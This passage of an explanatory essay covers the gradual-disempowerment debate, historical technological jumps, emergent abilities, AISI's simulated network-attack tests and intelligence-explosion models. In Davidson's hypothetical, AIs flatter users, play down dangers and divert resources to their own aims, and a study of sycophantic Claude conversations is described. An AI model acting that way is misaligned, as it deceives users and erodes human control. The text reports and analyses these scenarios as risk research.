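Lost skill would matter less if people could still change course. Davidson, whose takeoff model assumes a much faster transition, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that they could. Even if nobody earned wages, people would still own the companies and could tax any income AIs received. AIs might produce most culture, but people would choose what to consume. Because the problem develops slowly, people could also study it and respond with the help of powerful AI.

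Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence this way, but he expects it to pass to a small group of owners and officials rather than to nobody. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have strong reasons to cooperate before they lost control too. If AI reliably serves the people it works for, he guesses that a loss of control by everyone is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with bad aims. Rule by a tiny elite would still be a severe loss for most citizens, but it would not end human management.

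Kulveit replied that people can keep formal power while losing real power. British tax officials still collect revenue in the king's name, though he has hardly any say in how much they collect or how the government spends it. Shareholders could end up in the same position, because their property rights would depend on the state, and the state would depend on AI. Culture also largely forms what consumers want.

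The royal example also supports the other side. A commenter on Davidson's post points out that people noticed when English kings lost power. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and James II was deposed. Later monarchs gave up their remaining powers with those precedents in mind.

Jedlička builds a sociological criticism around this point. He reads the gradual scenarios as containing feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, and their societies as sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight over it, so the path could branch, reverse or jump. He calls one possible jump a "social singularity", a break in society that the mere expectation of superintelligence sets off, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a sound bank. His argument makes an unopposed slide less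 plausible, but the opposition could still lose, and the conflict itself could be dangerous.

### Whether loyal AIs would protect people

A truthful AI adviser could warn its users that they were losing control. Davidson thinks this defeats most versions of the scenario, which need AIs that are somewhat unfaithful but don't seek power. That combination might not last, because people could set millions of AIs to work on making AI more faithful. He also denies that leaving decisions to well-meaning, more competent AIs would be bad.

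Kulveit responds by asking whom the AIs would be loyal to. If a government's AIs serve the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever the AIs recommend. If the AIs serve the president personally, the republic becomes something close to a dictatorship. Ordinary citizens have little protection under either arrangement.

Davidson also constructs the strongest version of the scenario he can. In it, about twenty leading AI companies compete, as do several rival blocs of countries. Customers like AIs that flatter them and play down distant dangers, so companies stop selling more truthful ones. To keep up, people have to use AIs that give them a little of what they want but divert more than 99% of the resources to the AIs' own aims. Some people see what is happening, but others take their warnings as insults. Davidson finds this scenario more convincing than he had expected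 but still thinks it unlikely, partly because companies would want truthful AI for their own use.

### Measuring a loss of influence

Another objection is that "influence" is too vague to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) agrees that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal definition, and warns that small losses of control may go unnoticed until people have already given up their authority. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models the process as a flowchart in which AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford basic needs. That outcome can be measured, but measuring it would not show whether people who still lived comfortably had lost their power.

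*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered when they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic means of getting it back. This definition covers control that fades without an end date. The second condition separates disempowerment from ordinary delegation, in which people can still change the rules or take a decision back. It is also harder to check than the first, because it concerns what would happen if people tried to regain influence.

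In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for a narrower problem: exchanges that could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgements that weren't really their own, or with actions that went against their values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, because someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars still gets where they want to go.

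Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although a change in who sent ratings might explain the rise. Users also rated these conversations more favorably than average, which gives some support to Davidson's scenario of customers who prefer flattering AIs. But the study covers individuals, and most of the problems involved personal matters such as relationships, so it can't show whether people are losing influence over companies or governments.

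Institutions could measure part of that themselves. Sánchez proposes that hospitals test how well doctors perform without AI and track how often they overrule it. The bank in the example could run a similar test by slipping loans it knows are bad into the manager's queue. The manager would catch 80% of them in the first year and 5% in the fourth, a decline that wouldn't appear in the bank's ordinary error rate.

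## Whether technologies and AI skills arrive in jumps

Yudkowsky's examples of the nuclear reactor and the chimpanzee show that abrupt change can happen, but two cases can't show how common it is. The research group AI Impacts searched the history of technology to find out how often a single advance put a technology far ahead of its earlier trend.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts expresses the size of a jump as the number of years of progress it represents at the earlier rate. For the length of the longest bridge, for example, it divides the new increase by the earlier yearly increase. For a measure that grows exponentially, it uses doublings. If the largest ships had doubled in size every ten years, a ship eight times as large as any before it would be a jump of three doublings, or 30 years.

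*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the group's study of 37 trends. The group found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at once and clearly broke with the earlier trend, including the first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first nuclear weapons. Five more events clearly brought between ten and a hundred years of progress. Another 48 were at least ten years ahead of the best guess at the trend, but the earlier data were too sparse or erratic for this to be very surprising.

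Grace's figures for nuclear weapons compare explosives by how much TNT would do the same job as one unit of each. Over about a thousand years, this figure rose from 0.5 to 2, doubling every 500 years. In 1945 it reached about 4,500. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11 doublings, which would have taken roughly 5,600 years at the old rate, or about three million years if the earlier trend was a straight line. The exact number means little for so large a jump, but the bomb is far above the trend in both cases.

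Grace suggests several possible reasons for this jump. Fission was a newly discovered source of energy, a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, and the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than earlier research on explosives. Scientists also recognised that a fission bomb was possible only when it was already worth pursuing on a huge scale. AI has attracted huge investment too, but companies have been building and selling weaker versions for years, which makes a similar late jump less likely unless somebody discovers a very different method.

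Whether an advance counts as a jump also depends on the measure and on the trend people expected. Three of Grace's large jumps shrink or disappear when either one changes:

| Advance | Large jump if | Small or no jump if |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | the measure is explosive effect compared with TNT | the measure is explosive effect for the money |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | the message has 140 characters | the message has more than about 1,400 words, which a ship could carry faster |
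| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | people expected linear or exponential growth in ship size (about 400 years) | people expected the growth to keep accelerating, as it had been (11 to 13 years) |

The *Great Eastern* is the most relevant of these cases to AI. If AI progress is already accelerating, a forecaster who assumes it will continue at its old exponential rate will mistake ordinary acceleration for a jump.

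The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, shows how steady progress can produce a sudden jump in a record. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane flew at about 30 miles an hour. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But planes did not have the range to cross until they had been getting faster for 16 years, and the 1919 flight was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. There was no sign of this jump in earlier Atlantic crossing records, but there was in the speed and range of planes.

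### How far the record applies to AI

Large jumps occurred in 32% of the trends, but Grace treats this as an upper limit for technology in general. AI Impacts searched for discontinuities and offered bounties for suggestions, so its sample favours trends that people thought had jumped. Even in this sample, the average trend had only one large jump per thousand years, and large jumps accounted for 14% of progress.

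Jumps were more common in features of individual products, such as the size of a ship. These averaged 4.6 jumps of any size per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else. A builder can make a ship enormous by sacrificing other qualities, as with the *Great Eastern*, which ran at a loss for years. The three metrics closest to overall value had no jumps, although they were also the hardest to measure. This is some reason to expect jumps more often in particular AI skills than in general ability.

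The study included two records of progress in AI. Progress in computer chess was so smooth that a 2008 result four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that made image recognition much more accurate, was only a few years ahead of a short trend.

An earlier AI Impacts page, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, put the default chance of a large jump quite low. It found the arguments that AGI would be different "uncompelling, but not decisively so". By 2020 Grace had concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

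Of the fifteen trends that changed speed sharply at some point, fourteen had such a change at the same time as a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance, rose slowly to about 30 degrees above absolute zero over 75 years, then passed 90 in 1987 and reached around 125 by 1988. Grace calls the pattern across these trends a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, people who have just lived through one jump should prepare for faster progress afterwards, not a return to the old pace.

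### Sudden abilities in language models

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that language models gain some abilities suddenly as they grow. The examples included arithmetic with several digits, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Smaller models did no better than chance on these tasks, but scores rose quickly beyond a certain size. Also in 2022, Ganguli and colleagues warned that dangerous abilities might appear just as suddenly, giving developers little notice, according to *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026).

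Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests, an argument summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A test that counts only exactly correct answers gives no credit to a model that gets most of a sum right. If researchers instead measure how much probability the model assigns to each piece of the correct answer, they often find smooth, predictable improvement.

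The same thing happens with any pass mark. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a pass rate as the probability that a continuous score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the pass mark is 70 and a model's scores vary around its average with a standard deviation of 5. If successive models average 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80, they pass about 2%, 16%, 50%, 84% and 98% of the time. The average rises by five points each time, but the pass rate rises by 14 percentage points from the first model to the second and by 34 from the second to the third.

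Some abilities still seem to appear at a threshold when they are scored in a better way. Du and colleagues compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rather than by their size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that they found some abilities appear only once the loss falls to a tipping point, even with continuous scores. This is evidence that not every sudden ability is an illusion. But the tipping point is only where improvement begins, and a model could still improve gradually from there.

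*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuities in very small models too. The results in *Scaling Trends* also fit a phase transition, an abrupt reorganisation like water turning to ice, but its range of models was too narrow to settle the matter. Lu and colleagues (2024) offer a different explanation, in which apparently new abilities are new combinations of a model's existing memory, knowledge of language and skill at learning from examples in the prompt.

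These findings all concern particular tasks. They make it likely that some skills will keep surprising developers, but they don't show that a model's abilities ever all jump at the same time. The word "emergent" is also confusing because, as *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out, some researchers use it for any ability that developers didn't explicitly train for. Such an ability could improve smoothly.

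### A hundred steps in a row

A better score doesn't help when partial success is worthless, as in the earlier example of a 100-step job that one error ruins. If every step is equally reliable and errors are independent, the chance of finishing the job is the reliability of one step raised to the hundredth power. The last column below shows how long a job the same system would finish half the time.

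| Reliability of each step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Job it finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | about 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | about 693 steps |

Errors become ten times rarer with each row. An employer who needs 100-step jobs done sees the system go from useless to unreliable to good, while a researcher who records the length of job it can finish sees ordinary exponential growth, with a tenfold gain per row. This is one reason researchers track the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

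Even so, the change need not happen in one release. If each new model makes half as many errors as the last, starting from 90% reliability, the chance of finishing rises from 0.003% to 0.6%, 8%, 28%, 53%, 73% and 86%. People would see several mediocre models along the way. A developer would have to cut errors far more than usual, or release models less often, to go from almost certain failure to almost certain success in one release.

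In real work, an AI agent that notices its mistakes can often repair them, so better checking can raise its success rate even if it makes just as many errors at first. Steps also differ in difficulty. One very hard step can block a whole job, and an AI that learns to do that step may suddenly be able to finish the job without having improved at anything else.

### The December 2026 network test

Tests of hacking ability are a recent example, because an attack on a network takes many steps and evaluators often record only whether it succeeded. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never finished,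 but it completed 16 steps on average, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview. The rate of complete success rose from zero to 30%, while the average number of steps completed rose by less than half.

AISI then built a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results for three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. AISI had expected the test to remain a challenge for much longer. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

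Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the test conditions favoured the models in some ways. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The network had automated defences but no security staff to notice and respond to an attack. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials. The network was smaller than most company networks, which left less to navigate but also fewer ways in. AISI describes the result as a lower bound on what the models can do.

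A dozen runs can't measure a success rate precisely, so the change from no successes to nothing but successes may be smaller than it looks. A model with a 20% chance of success per run would fail twelve times in a row about 7% of the time, and a model with an 80% chance would succeed twelve times in a row equally often. If each model made about a dozen attempts, the results are therefore barely compatible with a rise from 20% to 80%. Under the simple assumptions of the 100-step example, even that rise would require errors to fall about sevenfold, however many steps the attack took. So either the newer models were much more reliable, or they could get past a particular obstacle that had stopped the older one.

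Other tests of the same two models show large gains, but not a jump from no success to complete success. The security company Irregular reports results from its own tests in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. In FrontierCyber, models must find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, and in CyScenarioBench they must carry out a whole attack.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% of completed runs |
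| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |

How sudden progress looks also depends on the limit set for each attempt. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median time of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. With a limit of 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra would have failed more than half of its runs, and progress from July to November would have looked much more gradual. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different instructions. AISI found earlier that raising the limit on computing power changes how fast AI seems to be advancing.

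A pass rate can hide progress as well as exaggerate it. Both Astra models have a perfect score on Zero Energy, but the newer one is almost three times as fast, and its median run costs $168, down from $429. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make two and a half times as many attempts on a company's network.

These results are only weak evidence of a jump in general ability. AISI regards hacking skill largely as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, so a big advance in hacking is some evidence of broader progress. But GPT-6 Astra, which broke into Zero Energy in every completed run, still failed about four-fifths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

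The effect on the people who manage AI can still be abrupt even if the underlying ability improved smoothly. An organisation that planned to strengthen its defences once a model solved Zero Energy would have seen no partial successes beforehand, whereas one that followed graded tests would have known that the older model could already complete about a quarter of Irregular's simulated attacks.

### What would count as a true discontinuity

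Nobody can calculate how many years of progress the Zero Energy result represents, because the test has no earlier trend and AISI can't quantify how much harder it is than The Last Ones. AI Impacts excludes measures that are only just rising from zero, so it would not count this result.

The length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete, which AISI measures by how long they take human experts, is a better candidate. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every 8 months. In February 2026 AISI revised the figure to 4.7 months, for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, and later models exceeded that trend too. A model that could suddenly handle tasks ten times as long would be 27 months ahead of the November trend but only 16 months ahead of the February one. Researchers therefore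 have to choose an expected trend before they can say whether a new model has broken it.

The historical standard of a ten-year jump is hardly usable for AI because the field moves so fast. With the length of tasks AI can manage doubling every 4.7 months, ten years of progress would multiply that length by almost 50 million. An AI that could manage one-hour tasks would have to jump to tasks that take a person more than 5,000 years. A two-year jump would be far too small for AI Impacts' list, but it would take AI from one-hour tasks to 34-hour tasks overnight. People who had planned to spend those two years learning to check such work would no longer have that time.

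For convincing evidence of a discontinuity, researchers would first have to choose a graded measure and a fixed computing budget before the test. Several successive models would then have to follow a clear trend, and a later one score far above it. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that the result should hold when the scoring method, the prompts or the sample of tasks changes. Researchers should also look for a mechanism, for example by disabling the part of the network that seems responsible and seeing whether the ability disappears. To show a jump in general ability, the same model would have to score equally far above the trend on many unrelated kinds of work.

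Only the company that trained the model could run the strongest test, which is to give the same tasks to all the intermediate versions saved during training. If the ability rose steadily from one version to the next, the jump that outsiders saw came from the gap between releases. If the ability was absent in one version and fully developed in the next, after little further training, even the developer would have had no version with a weaker form of it to learn from.

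## Whether AI that does AI research would speed itself up

AI could improve faster every month without any sudden jump. Many researchers expect this once AI does most of the work of building AI. Good and Bostrom described such a process in general terms, and Davidson's 2023 model included it as one of several causes of faster progress. More recently, researchers have tried to measure whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself.

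### The feedback loop

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give the fullest recent account. The 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. It consists of two steps that repeat:

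1. AI systems get better and faster at AI research, so they add to the research workforce.
2. The larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again.

Davidson's example of GPT-4's successors ended with about 30 million tasks running at once, and Chan and colleagues reach a similar figure for the chips OpenAI has now. They divide the ten trillion tokens that these chips can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 that a model produced in a day's work on a test of AI research skills. The result is the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the few thousand that the leading companies employ. This assumes that an expert-level AI needs about as much computing power to run as present systems.

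As AI takes over more research tasks, each improvement in AI speeds up a larger share of the work that leads to the next one. Hanson's objection that people have always used tools to make better tools applies here too, but a chip-design tool does only part of the work, and people set the pace of the rest.

Chan and colleagues expect AI to speed up its own development through software before hardware. Software here includes algorithms, code, training data and the methods a company uses to run its research. A company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. AI research is also mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, so AI may master it before most other work. The question is therefore whether software could improve explosively while the stock of chips stays the same.

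### A minimal model

Let A stand for the quality of AI software and C for all the research that has gone into it so far. The simplest assumption is that A = C^r, where r is the returns to research effort. Doubling the total research multiplies A by 1.6 if r is 0.7, by 2 if r is 1, and by 2.8 if r is 1.5.

After full automation, the number of AI researchers is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many of them on the same chips. C therefore grows at a rate proportional to A. The rest follows in four steps:

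1. Doubling A requires C to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.
3. The workforce is twice as large as it was at the same stage of the previous doubling.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

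| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 20 months | 7.2 years | 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 4.8 months | 2.4 months | 23 days | 26 months |

If r is 1, the AI researchers make up exactly for the growing difficulty of the research, and software keeps improving fourfold a year. Progress slows down if r is below 1 and speeds up if it is above 1. When it speeds up, the model soon gives an impossible result. With r at 1.5, the first ten doublings take 26 months and the infinitely many after that take less than three more, so software would become infinitely good after 29 months.

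The model's curve, called hyperbolic growth, reaches infinity in a finite time, which nothing real can do. Either r falls as the possible improvements run out, or something left out of the model, such as the time an experiment takes, begins to limit the rate of progress. The curve can still describe the period before those limits matter.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates after automation, but not its initial speed. If a company's research workforce suddenly grew a thousandfold, its progress would speed up a great deal even with r at 0.7, and then start to slow.

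Most published models use a more flexible equation, which the economist Charles Jones developed to explain economic growth:

**dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ**

E is the research effort at a given moment, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ measures how much faster the work goes when more researchers do it at the same time. In these models r equals λ/β, and progress again accelerates if r is above 1. In the minimal model λ is 1, so twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work, the time each doubling takes shrinks or grows more gradually.

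### What the historical record implies about r

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued from historical data that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three fields of AI by comparing an existing estimate of how quickly each field's software had improved with the growth in its number of published papers, a proxy for research effort. The table also includes two estimates from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). One is an earlier estimate for computer chess, and the other is Tadepalli's own, which mainly concerns how cheaply a model of a given ability can run.

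| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | about 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Efficiency of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the five ranges extend both above and below 1. Chess has the best data, because ratings record how strong the programs were over time. Its central value is below 1, but chess is also the field least like the research that AI companies do now.

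Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's figures to calculate how fast progress could become. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. According to a recent estimate, software improvements alone double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. Starting from that pace, nine doublings take about 17 months, compared with 40 if the pace stayed constant. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. The calculation assumes full automation, a constant r and no other bottlenecks. It also leaves out any immediate gain from adding millions of researchers.

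But a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers working at the same time would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic and blame the data, which are too poor to estimate λ and β separately. They hope the ratio between the two is more reliable. With the same r but a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

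The estimates of r have other weaknesses, some of which make it look too high and others too low:

- Companies' computing power grew enormously over the same period. Some improvements work well only in very large training runs, so part of the measured software progress may depend on computing power that would no longer be growing.
- Counting papers in one field misses ideas from others. Language models use a technique that came largely from computer vision, for example. If research effort outside the field grew more slowly, the true r is higher.
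- Most estimates cover only the main stage of training. They leave out later training and better tools for the finished model, which have also made AI more useful.
- The equation treats intelligence as a matter of numbers. If no crowd of mediocre researchers can replace one brilliant researcher, smarter AI would add more to research than the equation allows.

Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing power after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, instead of by counting papers. Weighted by cost, these inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year, while training efficiency improved about threefold. That gives an r of about 0.96, slightly below the threshold for acceleration. The result for language models therefore changes from probable acceleration to roughly breaking even, depending on how researchers measure effort.

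Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) finds the evidence inconclusive but recommends preparing for the possibility that returns to AI research are high enough for progress to accelerate itself. It cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates a probability of about 60% that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

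### Whether experiments would run short

Millions of AIs doing research would have to share a fixed number of chips for their experiments. How much this would slow them depends on whether extra thought can make up for a lack of experiments. Better researchers might choose their experiments more carefully, or learn the same thing from smaller ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for an answer in how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek had chosen between computing and staff. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies responded by using far more computing per employee, computing and researchers are probably good substitutes.

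Whitfill and Wu's estimate of whether computing can substitute for researchers depends on how computing is measured. Raw computing power suggests that it can, since each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with a rise of about 2.6% in computing per employee. But the largest training runs also grew, and a method that works in a small model may fail in a big one. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted experiments near the size of those runs, the figure fell to about zero. On that reading, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments, and an intelligence explosion would be possible only if new ideas became so much easier to find that a fixed human staff could have set it off too.

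The data are too weak to choose between the two results. They consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff counts include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of frontier-size experiments a company could run never changed, and the second result depends on that number.

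Researchers might instead be able to do without some experiments but not all. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes on computing. In a standard economic model, doubling labour alone would then raise research effort by only 26%, which cuts r to a third of its value. The estimate of 1.89 for language models becomes 0.63, and all their other central estimates also fall below 1.

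Better software could undo much of this penalty by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many test models of a given ability. But this helps only if the experiments can stay small. If companies use the same gains to train stronger models, and the test models have to become stronger in proportion, the number of useful experiments stays the same. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research might improve these methods. Extrapolation would have to keep improving, though. Whitfill and Wu show that testing at a thousandth of full size makes research faster but does not remove the bottleneck if that fraction stays fixed.

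Software progress could also speed up a lot before a shortage of experiments stopped an explosion. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example in which thought can only partly replace experiments. In that example, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold, so a year of progress at the present rate would take about 12 days.

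### Whether data would run short

Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of new text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress beyond 2028. Human experts may also have little to teach an AI that surpasses them. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly overcome these limits by letting a model attempt a task many times and learn from the attempts that succeed. This method suits AI research, where experiments are quick, better than it suits biology.

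Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports opposite views of how much this matters. Davidson expects companies to buy or create whatever data they need: "The market economy will find a way." Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, thinks the need for data will definitely slow an explosion. He thinks it takes real-world experience to learn how to design experiments, coordinate dozens of projects and judge which ideas are promising.

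If Reed is right, an AI might become extremely good at the measurable parts of AI research but much less good at everything else. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this a narrow acceleration. The self-improvement loop needs only the skills that improve AI software, so these could improve rapidly while the AI's usefulness in the wider economy rose slowly.

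### Tasks that AI can't yet do

The earlier figure of a tenfold speed-up when AI does 90% of the work assumes that research tasks are done in fixed proportions. But researchers can often substitute one kind of task for another, such as running many quick tests instead of making one difficult judgement. Tadepalli's main calculation allows for a moderate amount of substitution. In that calculation, with unlimited AI labour, research output could rise about sixfold when AI can do half the tasks and about 370-fold when it can do 90%.

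Tadepalli uses this model to show that an explosion requires AI to become both more capable, so that people have fewer tasks left to do, and more efficient, so that more AI workers fit on the same chips. If AI only became more efficient, progress would be limited by how fast people finished their remaining tasks. More capable AI takes on more tasks, so without efficiency gains the same computing power would be spread ever more thinly across them.

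Tadepalli measures capability by combining METR's figures on the length of tasks that AI can complete with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. Each time the maximum length doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work that people still had, so three doublings would leave people with about 7%. On this estimate, capability is growing more than three times as fast as an explosion requires, while efficiency, with an r of 1.07, is growing only just fast enough. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because it reflects the range of published estimates and the model leaves out the computing power used for experiments.

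The capability estimate assumes that a task is hard for AI only because it takes a person a long time, which is doubtful. Choosing a research direction, for example, may take a person an afternoon and still be the last thing AI learns to do well. On the other hand, the model gives little weight to AI surpassing people in such judgements, counting it only as greater efficiency.

Progress in hardware could help overcome the bottlenecks created by the remaining human tasks. A 2026 model by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek, which Chan and colleagues summarise, covers software and hardware together. In the model, an explosion is possible despite such bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough in both, because two weak feedback loops can sustain each other. For example, suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the rate of software progress by 0.6% and the rate of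 hardware progress by 0.5%, and an improvement in hardware has the same effects in reverse. Neither loop could sustain an acceleration alone, because each returns less than 1%, but together they return 1.1%. Hardware progress would still be slow, because it requires building factories.

Uneven automation might instead produce what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. Suppose training a model has two stages, which each use 50 units of computing. If AI makes one stage run on a hundredth of the computing but can't improve the other, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5. Progress would be rapid and then almost stop until AI learned to improve the second stage too. Some improvements are also inherently limited. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become only twice as fast. An acceleration that looks self-sustaining for a few months may therefore be a spurt.

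### Work that has to wait

Some research takes time no matter how many researchers there are. Training a leading model, for example, can take three months or more. If a company doubles its training efficiency, it can train an equally good model in half the time or use twice as much effective computing to train a better one in the same time, but not both. It can also keep improving a finished model with further training and better tools, though Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how much improvement this can bring.

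Many discoveries also depend on earlier ones. If a result requires ten experiments in a row and each takes three days, even a million researchers will need a month. The Jones equation doesn't include this limit. Ho and Whitfill note that it implies a large enough staff could make unlimited progress in five minutes. The equation has worked for economies in which research grew by a few percent a year, but it may fail badly when the workforce grows a thousandfold.

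The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a different equation, in which the current quality of software limits how much any amount of research can add at once. Adding researchers still helps, but less and less until the software improves. This is more realistic, though Ho and Whitfill note that the equation's values are even harder to estimate from existing data. Until someone estimates them, the 17-month figure is better understood as what happens if research never has to wait for the software to improve.

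Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines how growth depends on the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once around the loop. Each round adds a finite amount to the AI's ability, so infinite growth in a finite time would require infinitely many rounds in that time. This can happen only if the rounds get shorter fast enough. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to two years. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit.

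Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Rewriting the tools around a model may take seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes the model good, and rewriting them would soon stop helping. Designing a better training method takes months, and replacing the machines that make advanced chips takes decades. So he expects an explosion to go through several phases. Progress first accelerates as machines replace people and each generation takes less time. Once generation times can't get any shorter, progress continues at a steady but much higher growth rate. Finally, it levels off as the AI approaches some limit, which could be far below the greatest intelligence physically possible.

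This makes a literal singularity less likely without making the change much less abrupt. If r is again 1.5, and a round takes at least a month and at most doubles the quality of the software, the doublings get shorter until the ninth, after about two years, and then continue at one a month. Software would then improve about 4,000-fold a year, compared with roughly threefold in recent years. Yet no version would be more than twice as good as the one before, and progress would follow a smooth curve.

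Ord adds that growth does not have to accelerate indefinitely to be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast, people would have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

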